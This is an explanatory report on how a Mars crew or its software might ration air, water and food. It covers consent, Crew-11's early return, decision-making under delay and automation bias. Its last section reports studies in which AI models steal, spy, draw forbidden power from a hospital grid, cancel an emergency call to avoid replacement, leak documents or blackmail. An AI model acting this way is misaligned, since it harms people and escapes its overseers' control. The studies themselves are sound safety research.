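Astronauts know that spaceflight may kill them, but Dan's decision to board does not settle whether he accepted the damage to his kidneys. The Institute of Medicine describes an astronaut's consent as "binding and irrevocable" from launch. Unlike a volunteer in a medical trial, someone on the way to Mars cannot leave. The Institute concludes that NASA therefore owes astronauts more, including treatment during the flight and care afterwards.

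Accepting a risk is also different from letting someone else choose you to be harmed. A firefighter accepts that a roof might fall on her, but she hasn't agreed that her captain may lock her in a burning building to save the building next door. Dan accepted that the recycler might break and that the crew might run short of water, but he didn't agree to get less than he needed so that something else could have more.

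Before launch, crew members could explicitly agree to a rule that favours whoever is doing essential repairs. According to the National Academies chapter, consent is valid only if the person is competent, free from undue pressure and sufficiently well informed. Astronauts are clearly competent, but freedom from pressure is harder to ensure, because chances to fly are rare and astronauts may feel that refusing would harm their careers. At the time of the report, NASA's rules allowed the agency to remove astronauts from a mission if they declined to take part in its research. Someone who objected to the rationing rule might expect similar treatment.

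To be well informed, Dan would have to know how the rule would affect him. He would learn very little from agreeing that a computer may "maximise mission success". He would need to see what the computer did in a water shortage when one person had a kidney condition.

A rule is easier to accept when nobody knows who will lose by it. If all four astronauts are equally likely to fall ill, they have the same reasons to accept or reject a rule about sick crew members. If Dan already knows he has a kidney problem, he is agreeing to a rule that will probably put him at a disadvantage.

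The law also limits what people can agree to. The Institute notes that a victim's consent is not always a defence for the person who caused an injury, and that courts may refuse to enforce a contract harmful enough to be unconscionable. A signed waiver might therefore not protect the people who approved the software.

Hinkelbein and colleagues warn that fear of disqualification may lead astronauts to hide medical problems during selection. If being ill could also mean getting less water in flight, they would have a reason to hide illness from the life-support computer, which would then ration supplies based on false information.

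### Crew-11 came home early

Mike Fincke, whose crew had eaten some of the next crew's food in 2004, was back on the space station in January 2026. On 7 January, the day before his planned spacewalk, he suddenly couldn't speak for about 20 minutes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Mike Fincke Shares More About His Medical Event* (2026). In a statement NASA (2026) published in February, he said his crewmates and the flight surgeons on the ground had quickly stabilised him. But he needed advanced medical imaging, which the station didn't have.

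SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Decides to Bring Crew-11 Home Early, But Not an Emergency* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced his decision on 8 January. He said he had consulted the agency's chief medical officer, J.D. Polk, and other leaders, and had concluded that an early return was in the astronauts' best interest. The Space Review's *Prescriptions for space medicine* quotes Polk's reasoning: "Always, we err on the side of the astronaut's health and welfare."

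Fincke couldn't leave alone because a capsule is also its crew's lifeboat, so everyone who arrives in it has to leave in it, as Spaceflight Now's *Crew-11 to cut mission short and return to Earth* explains. Zena Cardman, Kimiya Yui and Oleg Platonov therefore lost about five weeks in orbit too. The crew had completed more than 140 experiments when they landed on 15 January, after 167 days in space, according to NASA (2026).

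The station's crew fell from seven to three, and managers postponed two spacewalks. Gizmodo reported that the remaining three would have less time for research because they had to focus on maintenance. The next crew launched on 13 February, and two other astronauts carried out Fincke's spacewalk in March.

NASA put Fincke's health ahead of the mission's scientific goals, but it also weighed the risk to the whole crew. The capsule could have left within hours, but because he was stable, managers took several days and followed normal procedures to avoid adding to that risk. NASA and the Russian space agency also put at least one American and one Russian on every capsule, so an early departure doesn't leave either half of the station without someone trained to run it. Chris Williams, who had arrived on a Soyuz, ran the American half alone for a month.

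The decision to bring Crew-11 home early is only modest evidence of what NASA would do if more were at stake. The crew had nearly finished its mission, its replacements were almost ready, and most of the lost work could wait. Bringing a crew home before it had reached Mars would be a much harder choice. By late March, tests after the early return still hadn't shown why Fincke had lost his speech, although nobody could have known on 8 January that they wouldn't.

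### When the crew cannot turn back

Bringing a sick astronaut home would take a week or two from the Moon and potentially years from Mars, according to The Space Review. Tom Marshburn, a doctor and former astronaut, told CBS News that space station crews have the tools to treat almost any medical event but could care for a very sick person for perhaps only a few days. A Mars crew might have to do so for hundreds of days. Station crews can also reach doctors in Houston at almost any hour, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Astronaut Mike Fincke retires. Space healthcare readies for next big mission* (2026), but a Mars crew would have to wait for every answer.

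On the station, NASA could give up research and get Fincke to a hospital. On the way to Mars, giving up research might free some water, power and working time for a patient, but the crew still couldn't reach a hospital. Once the crew had cancelled its experiments, further treatment would have to draw on supplies that the others might need to stay alive. At Mars, the crew would again have scientific goals it could give up, because it could stay in orbit instead of landing.

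The crew would also have to guess how much medicine to keep for later patients. Hinkelbein and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.06 medical emergencies per person per year, based on the general population. A newer model gives a rate of 0.017 needed evacuations per person per year on missions near Earth. For four people on an 850-day trip, the first rate predicts 0.56 emergencies and the second 0.16 needed evacuations. The rates measure different things, but a program would reserve much more medicine if it used the first.

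Such forecasts have been wrong before. Polk said NASA's models had predicted a medical evacuation from the station about every three years. If that rate had been right, the chance of going 25 years without one would have been about one in 4,000. The models were probably too pessimistic, or they counted illnesses that doctors treated on board. Software that withheld medicine from one patient because of a similar forecast could harm that person to protect a future patient who never fell ill.

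### A fixed limit or a weighted goal?

Engineers could protect Dan's health with a fixed limit or a weighted goal. A fixed limit would rule out any schedule that gave him less than three litres of water, however useful the water might be elsewhere. A weighted goal would assign a value to his health and let the program trade it against other goals.

Let $x$ be the number of litres the program takes from Dan each day for the experiment, up to one litre. Let $v$ be the value of each litre to the experiment, and $c$ the cost of each litre that Dan goes without. A simple weighted program chooses $x$ to maximise

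$$vx - cx$$

It takes the whole litre if $v$ is larger than $c$, and nothing if $v$ is smaller. Dan would therefore lose his kidney function if $v$ moved from 1% below $c$ to 1% above it, and engineers are unlikely to know either value that precisely.

If they squared the shortfall, as in the earlier food example, the program would maximise

$$vx - cx^2$$

The best choice is then $x = v/(2c)$, capped at one litre. This avoids the sudden jump, but Dan loses some water whenever the experiment has any value. If $v$ is a fifth of $c$, he loses a tenth of a litre every day. A fixed limit avoids both the jump and this daily loss, leaving Dan with three litres and the experiment with one.

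However, the limit must be one the mission can meet. The Institute of Medicine concluded that long missions would almost certainly violate some of NASA's existing health standards. Software that enforced every standard might find no acceptable schedule, even on the first day.

A shortage can have the same effect. Suppose the crew has 20 days to go and only 160 litres of water, or eight litres a day. Dan needs three litres a day and the others need six between them, so no schedule can meet everyone's needs, even with the experiment turned off. A program that never cuts anyone's share would issue nine litres a day and run out in just under 18 days, leaving the crew with no water for the last two. The weighted program produces an eight-litre schedule immediately. But unless engineers have added an alarm, the crew may not notice that the schedule gives someone less water than they need to stay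 healthy.

Ranking the limits by the harm they prevent would help. Dan needs his third litre to prevent permanent injury, while the others need their second to work normally. A program that put preventing injury first would give Dan three litres and the others about 1.67 each. Engineers could also rank the possible meanings of "the mission". They could forbid the program to take anyone below a health limit for scientific work, but allow it to do so to cool the computers needed to land.

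The National Academies chapter supports a similar approach for whole missions. It rejects both loosening health standards to make a long mission possible and creating a separate, weaker set for such missions. It would allow only rare exceptions, under criteria NASA sets before considering any particular flight. The suggested criteria include great urgency, no better alternative, and the astronauts' informed and voluntary agreement. Software could estimate the urgency and search for alternatives, but it couldn't tell whether Dan had agreed freely. A person would have to grant the exception, as the surgeon did during Apollo 13 when he relaxed the carbon dioxide limit.

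Ranking health against the mission doesn't settle what to do when there isn't enough to keep everyone alive. If a program has fixed limits, no schedule will satisfy them, and the crew will keep using up the supply while the program waits for instructions. A program that weights its goals will still pick a schedule, and if the weights reward the mission's output, it will tend to leave whoever contributes least without enough. Engineers who reject that outcome must either write another rule before launch or leave the choice to the crew, who may by then be exhausted, frightened and short of oxygen.

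## Can people decide well in the emergency itself?

A crew that has to share out a failing supply may have three weeks to decide how, or less than eight minutes. They can sleep on the decision and ask Earth for help in the slower cases, but can do neither in the fastest.

### Minutes for a leak, weeks for food

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel each way between Earth and Mars, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. At the greatest distance, a question and its answer would spend about 48 minutes in transit, though other estimates are nearer 40. The table compares that wait with how long each failure takes to have an effect, using figures from earlier sections. The small ship has ten cubic metres of air per person and the large one has 128, the same as the space station with a crew of seven. In the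 rows for air, water and food, the crew is assumed to have no reserve left.

| Failure | Harm | Time to effect | Answers from Earth that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull leak in a capsule the size of Orion | Pressure below the minimum | Under 8 minutes | 0 |
| Hull leak of 10 mmHg a minute on the station | Pressure below the minimum | 33 minutes | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops, small ship | 15 mmHg, the station's emergency level in 2010 | Under 7 hours | 8 |
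| Oxygen supply stops, small ship | Measurable impairment | 10 hours | 12 |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops, large ship | 15 mmHg | 3.5 days | About 105 |
| Oxygen supply stops, large ship | Measurable impairment | 5 days | 150 |
| No water | Death | About 3 days | About 90 |
| No food | Death | About 3 weeks | About 630 |

Reserves slow most of these failures. If the oxygen generator breaks but the tanks hold 100 kg of oxygen, four people can breathe for another month. In 2010 the space station's generator shut down after an electrical fault, and engineers on the ground took two days to decide that the crew should replace the faulty unit with a spare, according to NASA's 2022 study *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit*. A Mars crew could have discussed the same repair with Earth despite the delay, and could certainly discuss how to divide food or water. Even in Lin and Abney's case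 of the ship leaking five days from Mars, a crew with the largest possible store could exchange 27 messages with Earth before the first deadline.

A leak, by contrast, may leave too little time for advice from Earth. On the station, the crew must retreat after about 23 of the 33 minutes. If a Mars crew had the same time, Earth's answer would come too late at the longest delay. When Mars is closest, an answer takes eight minutes, so the crew might get two before retreating. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* accepts that either the crew or the ship's automation will have to handle incidents that need immediate action.

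Besides distance, the Moon or the Sun can cut a crew off from Earth. On 6 April 2026, NASA's Artemis II mission lost contact for about 40 minutes while its Orion capsule passed behind the Moon. Nothing went wrong, but if the leak in the table's first row had begun when contact was lost, the pressure would have reached the minimum half an hour before Houston could hear about it. A Mars crew will lose contact for nearly two weeks when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, according to *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024). A water shortage could begin and become lethal in that time, but planners know the dates years ahead, and relay satellites could keep the link open.

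Old instructions can also cause trouble when contact returns. According to Eurasia Review, a command that was right when Earth sent it may be wrong by the time the ship receives it. If Earth orders a smaller water ration while the crew is repairing the recycler, the order could arrive after the shortage has ended. Software that applied it automatically would cut the crew's water unnecessarily.

The time available to respond also starts running out when a failure occurs, even if no one has noticed it, as the station's food shortage in 2004 showed. NASA's flight controllers currently estimate the time between a failure and its effects. A Mars mission would need to make that estimate on board the ship.

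### Urgent faults are common

The NASA study counted serious, unexpected faults that needed urgent diagnosis. The space station had 33 up to 2019, or about 1.7 a year. In its first six years, when the equipment was new, the rate was three to four a year. The 11 crewed Apollo flights, which lasted around ten days each, had 35, or roughly one every three days.

A Mars ship would also be new. At the station's early rate, it would have seven to nine urgent faults over an 850-day trip, and even at the station's long-term average it would have about four. If faults occur independently at that average rate, the chance of completing the trip without one is about 2%. The study estimates only that the chance of such a fault during the journey exceeds 50%, and it calls that estimate conservative.

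These counts cover every system on the vehicle, so only some of the faults would threaten the air, water or food. But a crew can't ration sensibly until it understands the fault well enough to predict how long the repair will take.

Until now, people on the ground have done most of that work. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that crews on ten of the 11 Apollo flights relied heavily on mission control during a significant fault. On Apollo 13, controllers thought the capsule's last working fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar module and copy navigation data to it in that time, but the usual procedure took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened it as they read it out, while the crew asked questions and confirmed each step. In *Effects of Communication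 Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues think that even the 5 to 14 seconds of delay expected on new Moon missions might have disrupted that conversation.

Being close to Earth also gives crews more time to decide. Buckland and colleagues point out that if the station leaks oxygen, engineers can spend longer considering what to do because more could be delivered. A ship on its way to Mars would have only the supplies it carried.

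### Eighty specialists and four astronauts

In December 2013 software on the space station shut down one of its two cooling loops because the loop had become dangerously cold. This put half the station's systems at risk of overheating. More than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022, *Risks From Decreasing Ground Support*). Controllers told the astronauts to carry on as normal while people in Houston restarted the pump, decided which equipment to switch off and looked for the cause. A valve had stuck about 30 degrees from where it should have been, and no sensor measured its position directly. The crew eventually replaced the whole pump module on a spacewalk.

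Parisi, Panontin and colleagues worked out how the first two hours of the emergency would go if it happened on the way to Mars. Two astronauts would have to restart the pump, one following the procedure and the other checking each step. The other two would have to decide which systems to shut down. The first advice from Earth would be based on the ship's condition about 55 minutes earlier, allowing 20 minutes for the signal to travel each way and 15 for the engineers to think.

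That delay would hardly affect advice about drinking water, because four people drink less than half a litre in 55 minutes. The bigger problem is that everyone aboard would already be busy, so if the cooling failure also stopped the water recycler, nobody would be free to work out rations. A program that drew up a safe schedule for the next few hours would help even if the crew later rewrote it.

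The ground team is hard to replace because its members specialise. More than 80 experts support the station at any one time, with a combined total of about 660 years of experience on particular systems. NASA estimates that four astronauts would bring about 91 years of relevant work. A training expert quoted in a presentation by Buckland and colleagues argues that adding up years is misleading, because four people with 25 years each on four systems can't replace ten people with ten years each on ten systems, though both groups have 100 years in total.

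More training before launch can't fully prepare a Mars crew to decide well in an emergency. Wu reports in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* that astronauts now train for about ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, an 850-day mission would require 23 years of training. Flight experts think a Mars crew should train for at most two years.

Experiments have confirmed that communication delay slows teams down, but they haven't tested the longest delays. Vera and colleagues describe a computer simulation of life support in which 24 teams of three took significantly longer to repair faults with a five-minute delay each way than with none. In another set of trials, once the delay reached five minutes, crews performed about as well as crews with no contact at all. The 2024 review by Parisi and colleagues found only four papers on problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, all of which used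 five minutes rather than the maximum.

Software could take over some of the monitoring. The station has more than 300,000 sensors, far too many for four people to follow, and its crews don't usually see the data that controllers watch. In 2022, Buckland and colleagues expected AI to help with this but not to replace human creativity and problem-solving. AI has advanced so much since then that their prediction is a poor guide to what a current system could diagnose. But a program still can't observe a valve position that no sensor measures.

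### Thinking in bad air

A shortage of breathable air can impair the judgement the crew needs to deal with it. How soon this happens depends on which gas is the problem.

In the station leak described above, oxygen pressure would fall to the impairment level of 140 mmHg after about ten minutes. It would be about 117 mmHg when the crew had to retreat. That is close to what airline passengers breathe at cruising altitude, so people who left on time should still be able to think fairly clearly. At the total pressure limit of 490 mmHg, oxygen pressure would be about 103 mmHg, roughly the level in La Paz, Bolivia, where visitors often get headaches.

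The danger is much greater for anyone who stays behind to save one more module. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to expect 20 to 30 minutes of useful consciousness at 18,000 feet and only three to five at 25,000 feet. If the leak continued at the same relative rate, the station would fall to the pressures found at those altitudes after about 53 and 75 minutes. People who are short of oxygen often feel well, or even cheerful, and don't notice that they are making mistakes, so a pressure gauge is more reliable than the crew's sense of how well they are coping.

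Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether mild exposure to carbon dioxide impairs decision-making. In *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?* (Satish, Mendell and colleagues, 2012), 22 people managed a simulated crisis in an office-like room for two and a half hours at each of three carbon dioxide levels. They scored lower on six of nine measures of decision-making at 0.76 mmHg than at 0.46 mmHg, and lower on seven at 1.9 mmHg. Space station crews normally live at 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, so if this result applied in orbit, they would make poor decisions every day.

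In *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition in astronaut-like subjects*, Scully, Basner and colleagues (2019) tested 22 people, chosen to resemble astronauts, at carbon dioxide pressures of up to 3.8 mmHg. Performance did not decline steadily as the pressure rose. Most scores dipped at 0.9 mmHg, but scores at the two higher levels were similar to or better than those at the lowest. Mild exposure therefore seems a weak reason to distrust a crew's decisions.

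Crews have reported fatigue and nausea at carbon dioxide levels above 4.5 mmHg. In *A Primer on Long-Duration Life Support*, mceglowski writes that much more than 5% carbon dioxide (38 mmHg at normal air pressure) will incapacitate a crew. If carbon dioxide removal failed in the small ship when the level was already 3 mmHg, the level would pass 4.5 mmHg in less than an hour and 38 mmHg after about 19 hours.

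Waiting as long as possible before considering an irreversible act, as advised earlier, gives a crew time to check its gauges, but people may be less able to interpret them as the air gets worse. In the first hour, the crew could agree on how they would choose and what evidence would convince them that a choice was necessary. They could then put off the choice without having to work out a procedure while ill.

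Tiredness has less predictable effects. Apollo 13's crew got home on very little sleep. In a life-support simulation, volunteers who had been awake for more than 20 hours kept up their main task with the help of a computerised aid. They also checked its advice more carefully than rested people did. But they did worse on their side tasks, which included recording the carbon dioxide level once a minute. A tired crew might deal well with an alarm but miss a shortage developing elsewhere.

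### Everyone aboard needs the supply

Even a rested crew with clean air would have a conflict of interest. A crew member who estimates how much water each person needs is also estimating their own ration. A commander who thinks the landing will fail without her may be right, but she is a poor judge of it because her own survival is at stake.

Small exaggerations of need can distort rationing. Suppose four people have 200 litres of water for 20 days, exactly enough for 2.5 litres each per day. If one of them claims to need 2.75 and a program divides the water in proportion to need, that person gets 2.68 litres a day and the others get 2.44. If all four exaggerate by the same amount, nobody gains, but the program calculates that the water will last only 18 days and wrongly reports a shortage.

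The record of real crews is mixed. Padalka and Fincke didn't report how much of their successors' food they ate, while Apollo 13's crew drank less water than the doctor advised, in order to protect the common supply. Neither crew faced lethal scarcity, but most of the trapped groups that Freitas studied did, and they didn't kill one another.

People on Earth don't need the ship's supplies, which makes them better judges of a disputed ration than the crew. They aren't fully neutral, since a space agency has a mission and a reputation to protect, but giving an astronaut more water doesn't leave them with less. They also have time to help when the dispute is about food or water. The crew's conflict of interest therefore matters most in a fast emergency, when there is no time to ask anyone else.

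A crew can divide water equally without help from Earth or a computer. In a crew of four, for example, one person fills four bottles and takes whichever is left after the others have chosen. Anyone who fills them unevenly will probably get the smallest share. This method doesn't work when people need different amounts, and it can't divide cabin air.

### Approving a machine's advice

Keeping a human in the loop can combine a computer's speed with a person's judgement, but only if the person examines the computer's recommendation before approving it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly checking it against other evidence.

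In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They trained 56 engineering students to find and repair faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout, while the other three had a program that diagnosed each fault. In the first of these three groups, the program only diagnosed the fault. In the second, it also listed the necessary actions, and in the third, it carried them out once the student approved.

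The researchers told the students that the program was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis. The program gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Program diagnosed only | 6 of 14 |
| Program also listed the actions | 7 of 14 |
| Program also carried out the actions after approval | 5 of 14 |

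In the group without a program, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault wasn't especially difficult, so the advice seems to have misled the students who used the program.

Requiring the crew to look at the data before approving wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error, but they had spent less time on each one than the students who caught it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log of these students' actions would show that they had made all the necessary checks.

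But the program also prevented many mistakes. When it was right, students using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly at the first attempt, while those working by hand got about 91% right. When it was wrong, 43% of the students using it were wrong too. If those rates held, people would make fewer mistakes with the program than without it as long as it was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Removing the program would prevent the rare errors that people share with it, but they would make ordinary errors more often.

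That trade is less attractive for rationing than for repairs. In the simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so the student soon discovered the mistake and could try again. If a program underestimates how much food someone needs, no warning light comes on, and the crew might only find out from that person's weight two weeks later.

Expertise doesn't remove the bias, so it could affect astronauts even though they know their systems better than students trained for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots handling simulated ice on their aircraft. An aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel through the controls that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the ice.

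Training on failures helps, but perhaps only with the kind of failure people have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had some of their 24 participants experience a system that gave no alarm when it should have. Those people later watched more carefully for missing alarms, but were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. A crew that had practised with an oxygen alarm that failed to sound might still accept a bad rationing schedule.

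People can approve a simple recommendation quickly. Students in the simulation usually took 20 to 30 seconds to check the program's diagnosis and act on it, so there would be time to do this even in an eight-minute leak. They checked less thoroughly as the faults became more complicated. On the hardest faults, the group whose program carried out the repairs tended to skip the extra tests needed to rule out a second explanation. A rationing schedule may depend on a repair forecast, four people's needs and several linked tanks, so a crew in a hurry would probably check only part of it.

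One experiment that Manzey and colleagues discuss suggests that people may pay more attention when software will act unless they veto it than when it waits for them to press a button. People whose aid would act by itself after a fixed interval spent more time checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only advised them, and they coped better when the aid failed completely. The result is hard to interpret, because the two groups worked under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice.

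### Losing the skill to take over

A crew that relies on software for months may also forget how to manage without it. At the end of the 2012 experiment, all the students had to work by hand again. Those whose program had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the oxygen within its target range better than they had at the start, while those whose program had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues consider this evidence weak, but the students had used the program for only two hours, far less than a crew would.

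On a Mars mission the gap would be far longer. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, expect the benefit of training before launch to fade during the flight, while the crew learns more about its ship by dealing with faults. Software that handled every fault by itself would take away that experience. Wu adds that automation can increase people's workload in unusual situations if its designers didn't consider how people would work with it. In the worst case, the system would start behaving strangely and the crew would have to take over, having rarely operated it.

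Crews could keep the skill by doing some of the work themselves when nothing is wrong. Once a month, for example, they could count the food, calculate how long it would last, and only then look at the computer's figure. The exercise would use up no supplies. If the two answers differed, the crew would know that either they or the computer had made a mistake, and they would still have time to find it.

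## How do AI models choose when survival is at stake?

A computer doesn't get tired or short of breath, but it could still share out oxygen badly. Most of the evidence on how AI would choose comes from large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and, given tools, take actions. Researchers have tested them in text simulations of shortages and asked them medical questions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. These tests did not involve flight software, and the learned life-support controllers described earlier work quite differently. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may behave differently, so each result applies only to the models named with it.

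### A robot that had to eat

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trapped a robot, its owner and another resident in a simulated town with no food coming in. They tested five models as the robot and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control the two humans. Each character started with 15 units of food, needed three a day to stay healthy and could die after a day without eating. The characters could talk, give food away or take it from each other. The team ran each model three times and used an AI system to search the logs for wrongdoing such as theft, deception and spying.

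The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 wrongs per run. Most were spying, which included watching the owner for chances to get extra food. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini 0.3, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none. No robot stole food or killed anyone.

These runs are weak evidence about scarcity because the robots starved after an average of one to three days with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food uneaten. A model that can't keep its own character fed isn't ready to plan a crew's meals, regardless of how ethical its choices are.

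Chen and colleagues then changed the simulation so that it automatically fed any starving character who still had food. Four of the models committed no wrongs under this change. But when the team added instructions meant to get around the models' safety training, the count rose to between 181 and 244 wrongs per run, with GPT-4o committing the most.

The ordinary instructions already put pressure on the robot by stating that "avoiding death is always your top priority" and that it was able to rob or steal. An engineer might write something like the first instruction for a life-support computer that must keep running.

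In the last test, the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other resident had 100. The team asked three models for the robot's first daily plan, ten times each. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 wrongful acts, including 17 thefts, and o4-mini's contained two thefts. DeepSeek-V3's contained none. When the team added a prompt about ethics, none of the models' plans contained any wrongful acts. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one-day plans. Many people would also excuse a starving person for taking one unit from a neighbour who had 100.

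### Taking power from a hospital

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation called DECIDE-SIM in which no agent had to do harm to survive. Four copies of the same model each controlled an agent that used one unit of power per turn for 13 turns. An agent that ran out shut down permanently. Agents could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give power to each other, or take 10 units from the city grid. The researchers told them that their main goal was to survive, that the grid powered hospitals and homes, and that taking from it was forbidden because it directly harmed people.

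Each agent needed 12.5 units to last the whole simulation. In the scarce version, each started with 10 and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew 2.5. In the plentiful version, each started with 30. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Uses of the grid, plentiful | Uses of the grid, scarce | Agents surviving, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
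| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the size of the supply. Gemini 2.0 Flash's four agents spent 36 of their combined 52 turns taking power from the grid that serves hospitals and homes. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the 11 models used the grid, but o4-mini's agents used it nearly 27 times even when each had more than twice the power it needed. The three models that used the grid most would rank highest if judged only by survival.

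Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents spared the hospitals, but more than half of them shut down in the scarce version, even though all four could have survived. Mohammadi and Yavari's totals imply that the agents drew all 10 units from the battery, so some must have taken more than 2.5 and left others short. They could have corrected this by transferring power, but they never did. The agents refused to harm outsiders but were poor at dividing a supply among themselves, which is the skill a rationing program would need.

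Mohammadi and Yavari tried two methods of reducing grid use by two of the heaviest users. One told the agents in advance that using the grid would make them feel guilty and that sharing power would feel satisfying. The other added a message to an agent's next few turns after it acted, saying that it felt strong guilt if it had used the grid or satisfaction if it had shared power. A fuller version also stored a memory of each time an agent used the grid.

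| Remedy, scarce version | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Feelings described in advance | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Messages after the act | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Messages and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that describing the feelings in advance works far less well. This is true for Qwen, but the first two remedies worked almost equally well for Gemini. Some agents told about the guilt in advance planned to use the grid anyway and make amends later.

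Even the best result, 3.9 uses, is about one per agent. The guilt message appears only after an offence, so it can't prevent the first one. With oxygen, the first offence might kill someone. Engineers could prevent it by giving the crew a valve that the software can't close.

### A computer can have a stake too

In both simulations, the models' characters needed the supply themselves. A ship's computer needs power and cooling rather than food or oxygen, and cooling took most of the water on Apollo 13. Allocation software that acted to keep itself running would have a conflict of interest if the crew had to shut it down to save water.

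Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models would let someone die to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reported the results that June. Each model played an assistant at a fictional company, where an executive was about to replace it with a system with different goals. The executive was then trapped in a room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. The assistant could cancel the automatic call for help, but its instructions allowed this only for false alarms.

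In 100 trials per model, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call 94 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 90, Claude Opus 4 65 and GPT-4.1 54. Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled it 22 times, GPT-4.5 7 times and Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the call in more than 1% of trials when they had no conflict with the executive, so confusion alone probably doesn't explain the results.

Anthropic describes the scenario as "extremely contrived". Its researchers repeatedly revised the main scenarios to make two of the company's own models misbehave more often, and tried to remove harmless ways for a model to reach its goal. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

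Related tests suggest that the goal people give a model strongly affects its behavior. In one, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents to a rival company in 84% of trials when its stated goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Direct prohibitions helped less. In a scenario where the same model could blackmail the executive, telling it not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

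### The chance of harm and the cost of a mistake

A model with no stake in the outcome can still allocate badly, either because it misjudges who needs help or because it puts the wrong value on helping them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two errors apart. They began with an earlier test by other researchers, in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer medical service, sent only 48% of emergency cases to hospital and told some people with life-threatening conditions to see a doctor within a day or two.

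Yamin and colleagues gave the same written cases to six newer models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or what would happen next. In a separate conversation, they asked it what the patient should do. They then compared the two sets of answers to work out how high the probability had to be before the model told a patient to go to hospital.

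That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $M$ the cost of missing one and $W$ the cost of an unnecessary hospital visit. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of $pM$, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$. Hospital is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)W$, which means

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the patient should go to hospital when the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

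The models were good at recognising who was in danger. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the four main models assigned the emergency a higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. Much of the failure seems to have come from how the two mistakes were weighted. This doesn't explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates should have allowed. The researchers could also no longer test the original service.

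The same separation could apply, for example, when software that allocates oxygen must decide whether to give the last portable breathing set to a crew member who is breathless after a fire.

1. The software estimates the probability that they need it from medical readings alone, without knowing how much oxygen is left. Suppose the answer is 20%.
2. People set the cost of each mistake. Using the set unnecessarily matters little if the crew can refill it, but much more if someone else may need it in the next hour.
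3. The software compares the 20% with the threshold. If withholding the set from someone who needs it is ten times as bad as wasting it, the threshold is 9% and the person gets the set. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33% and they don't.

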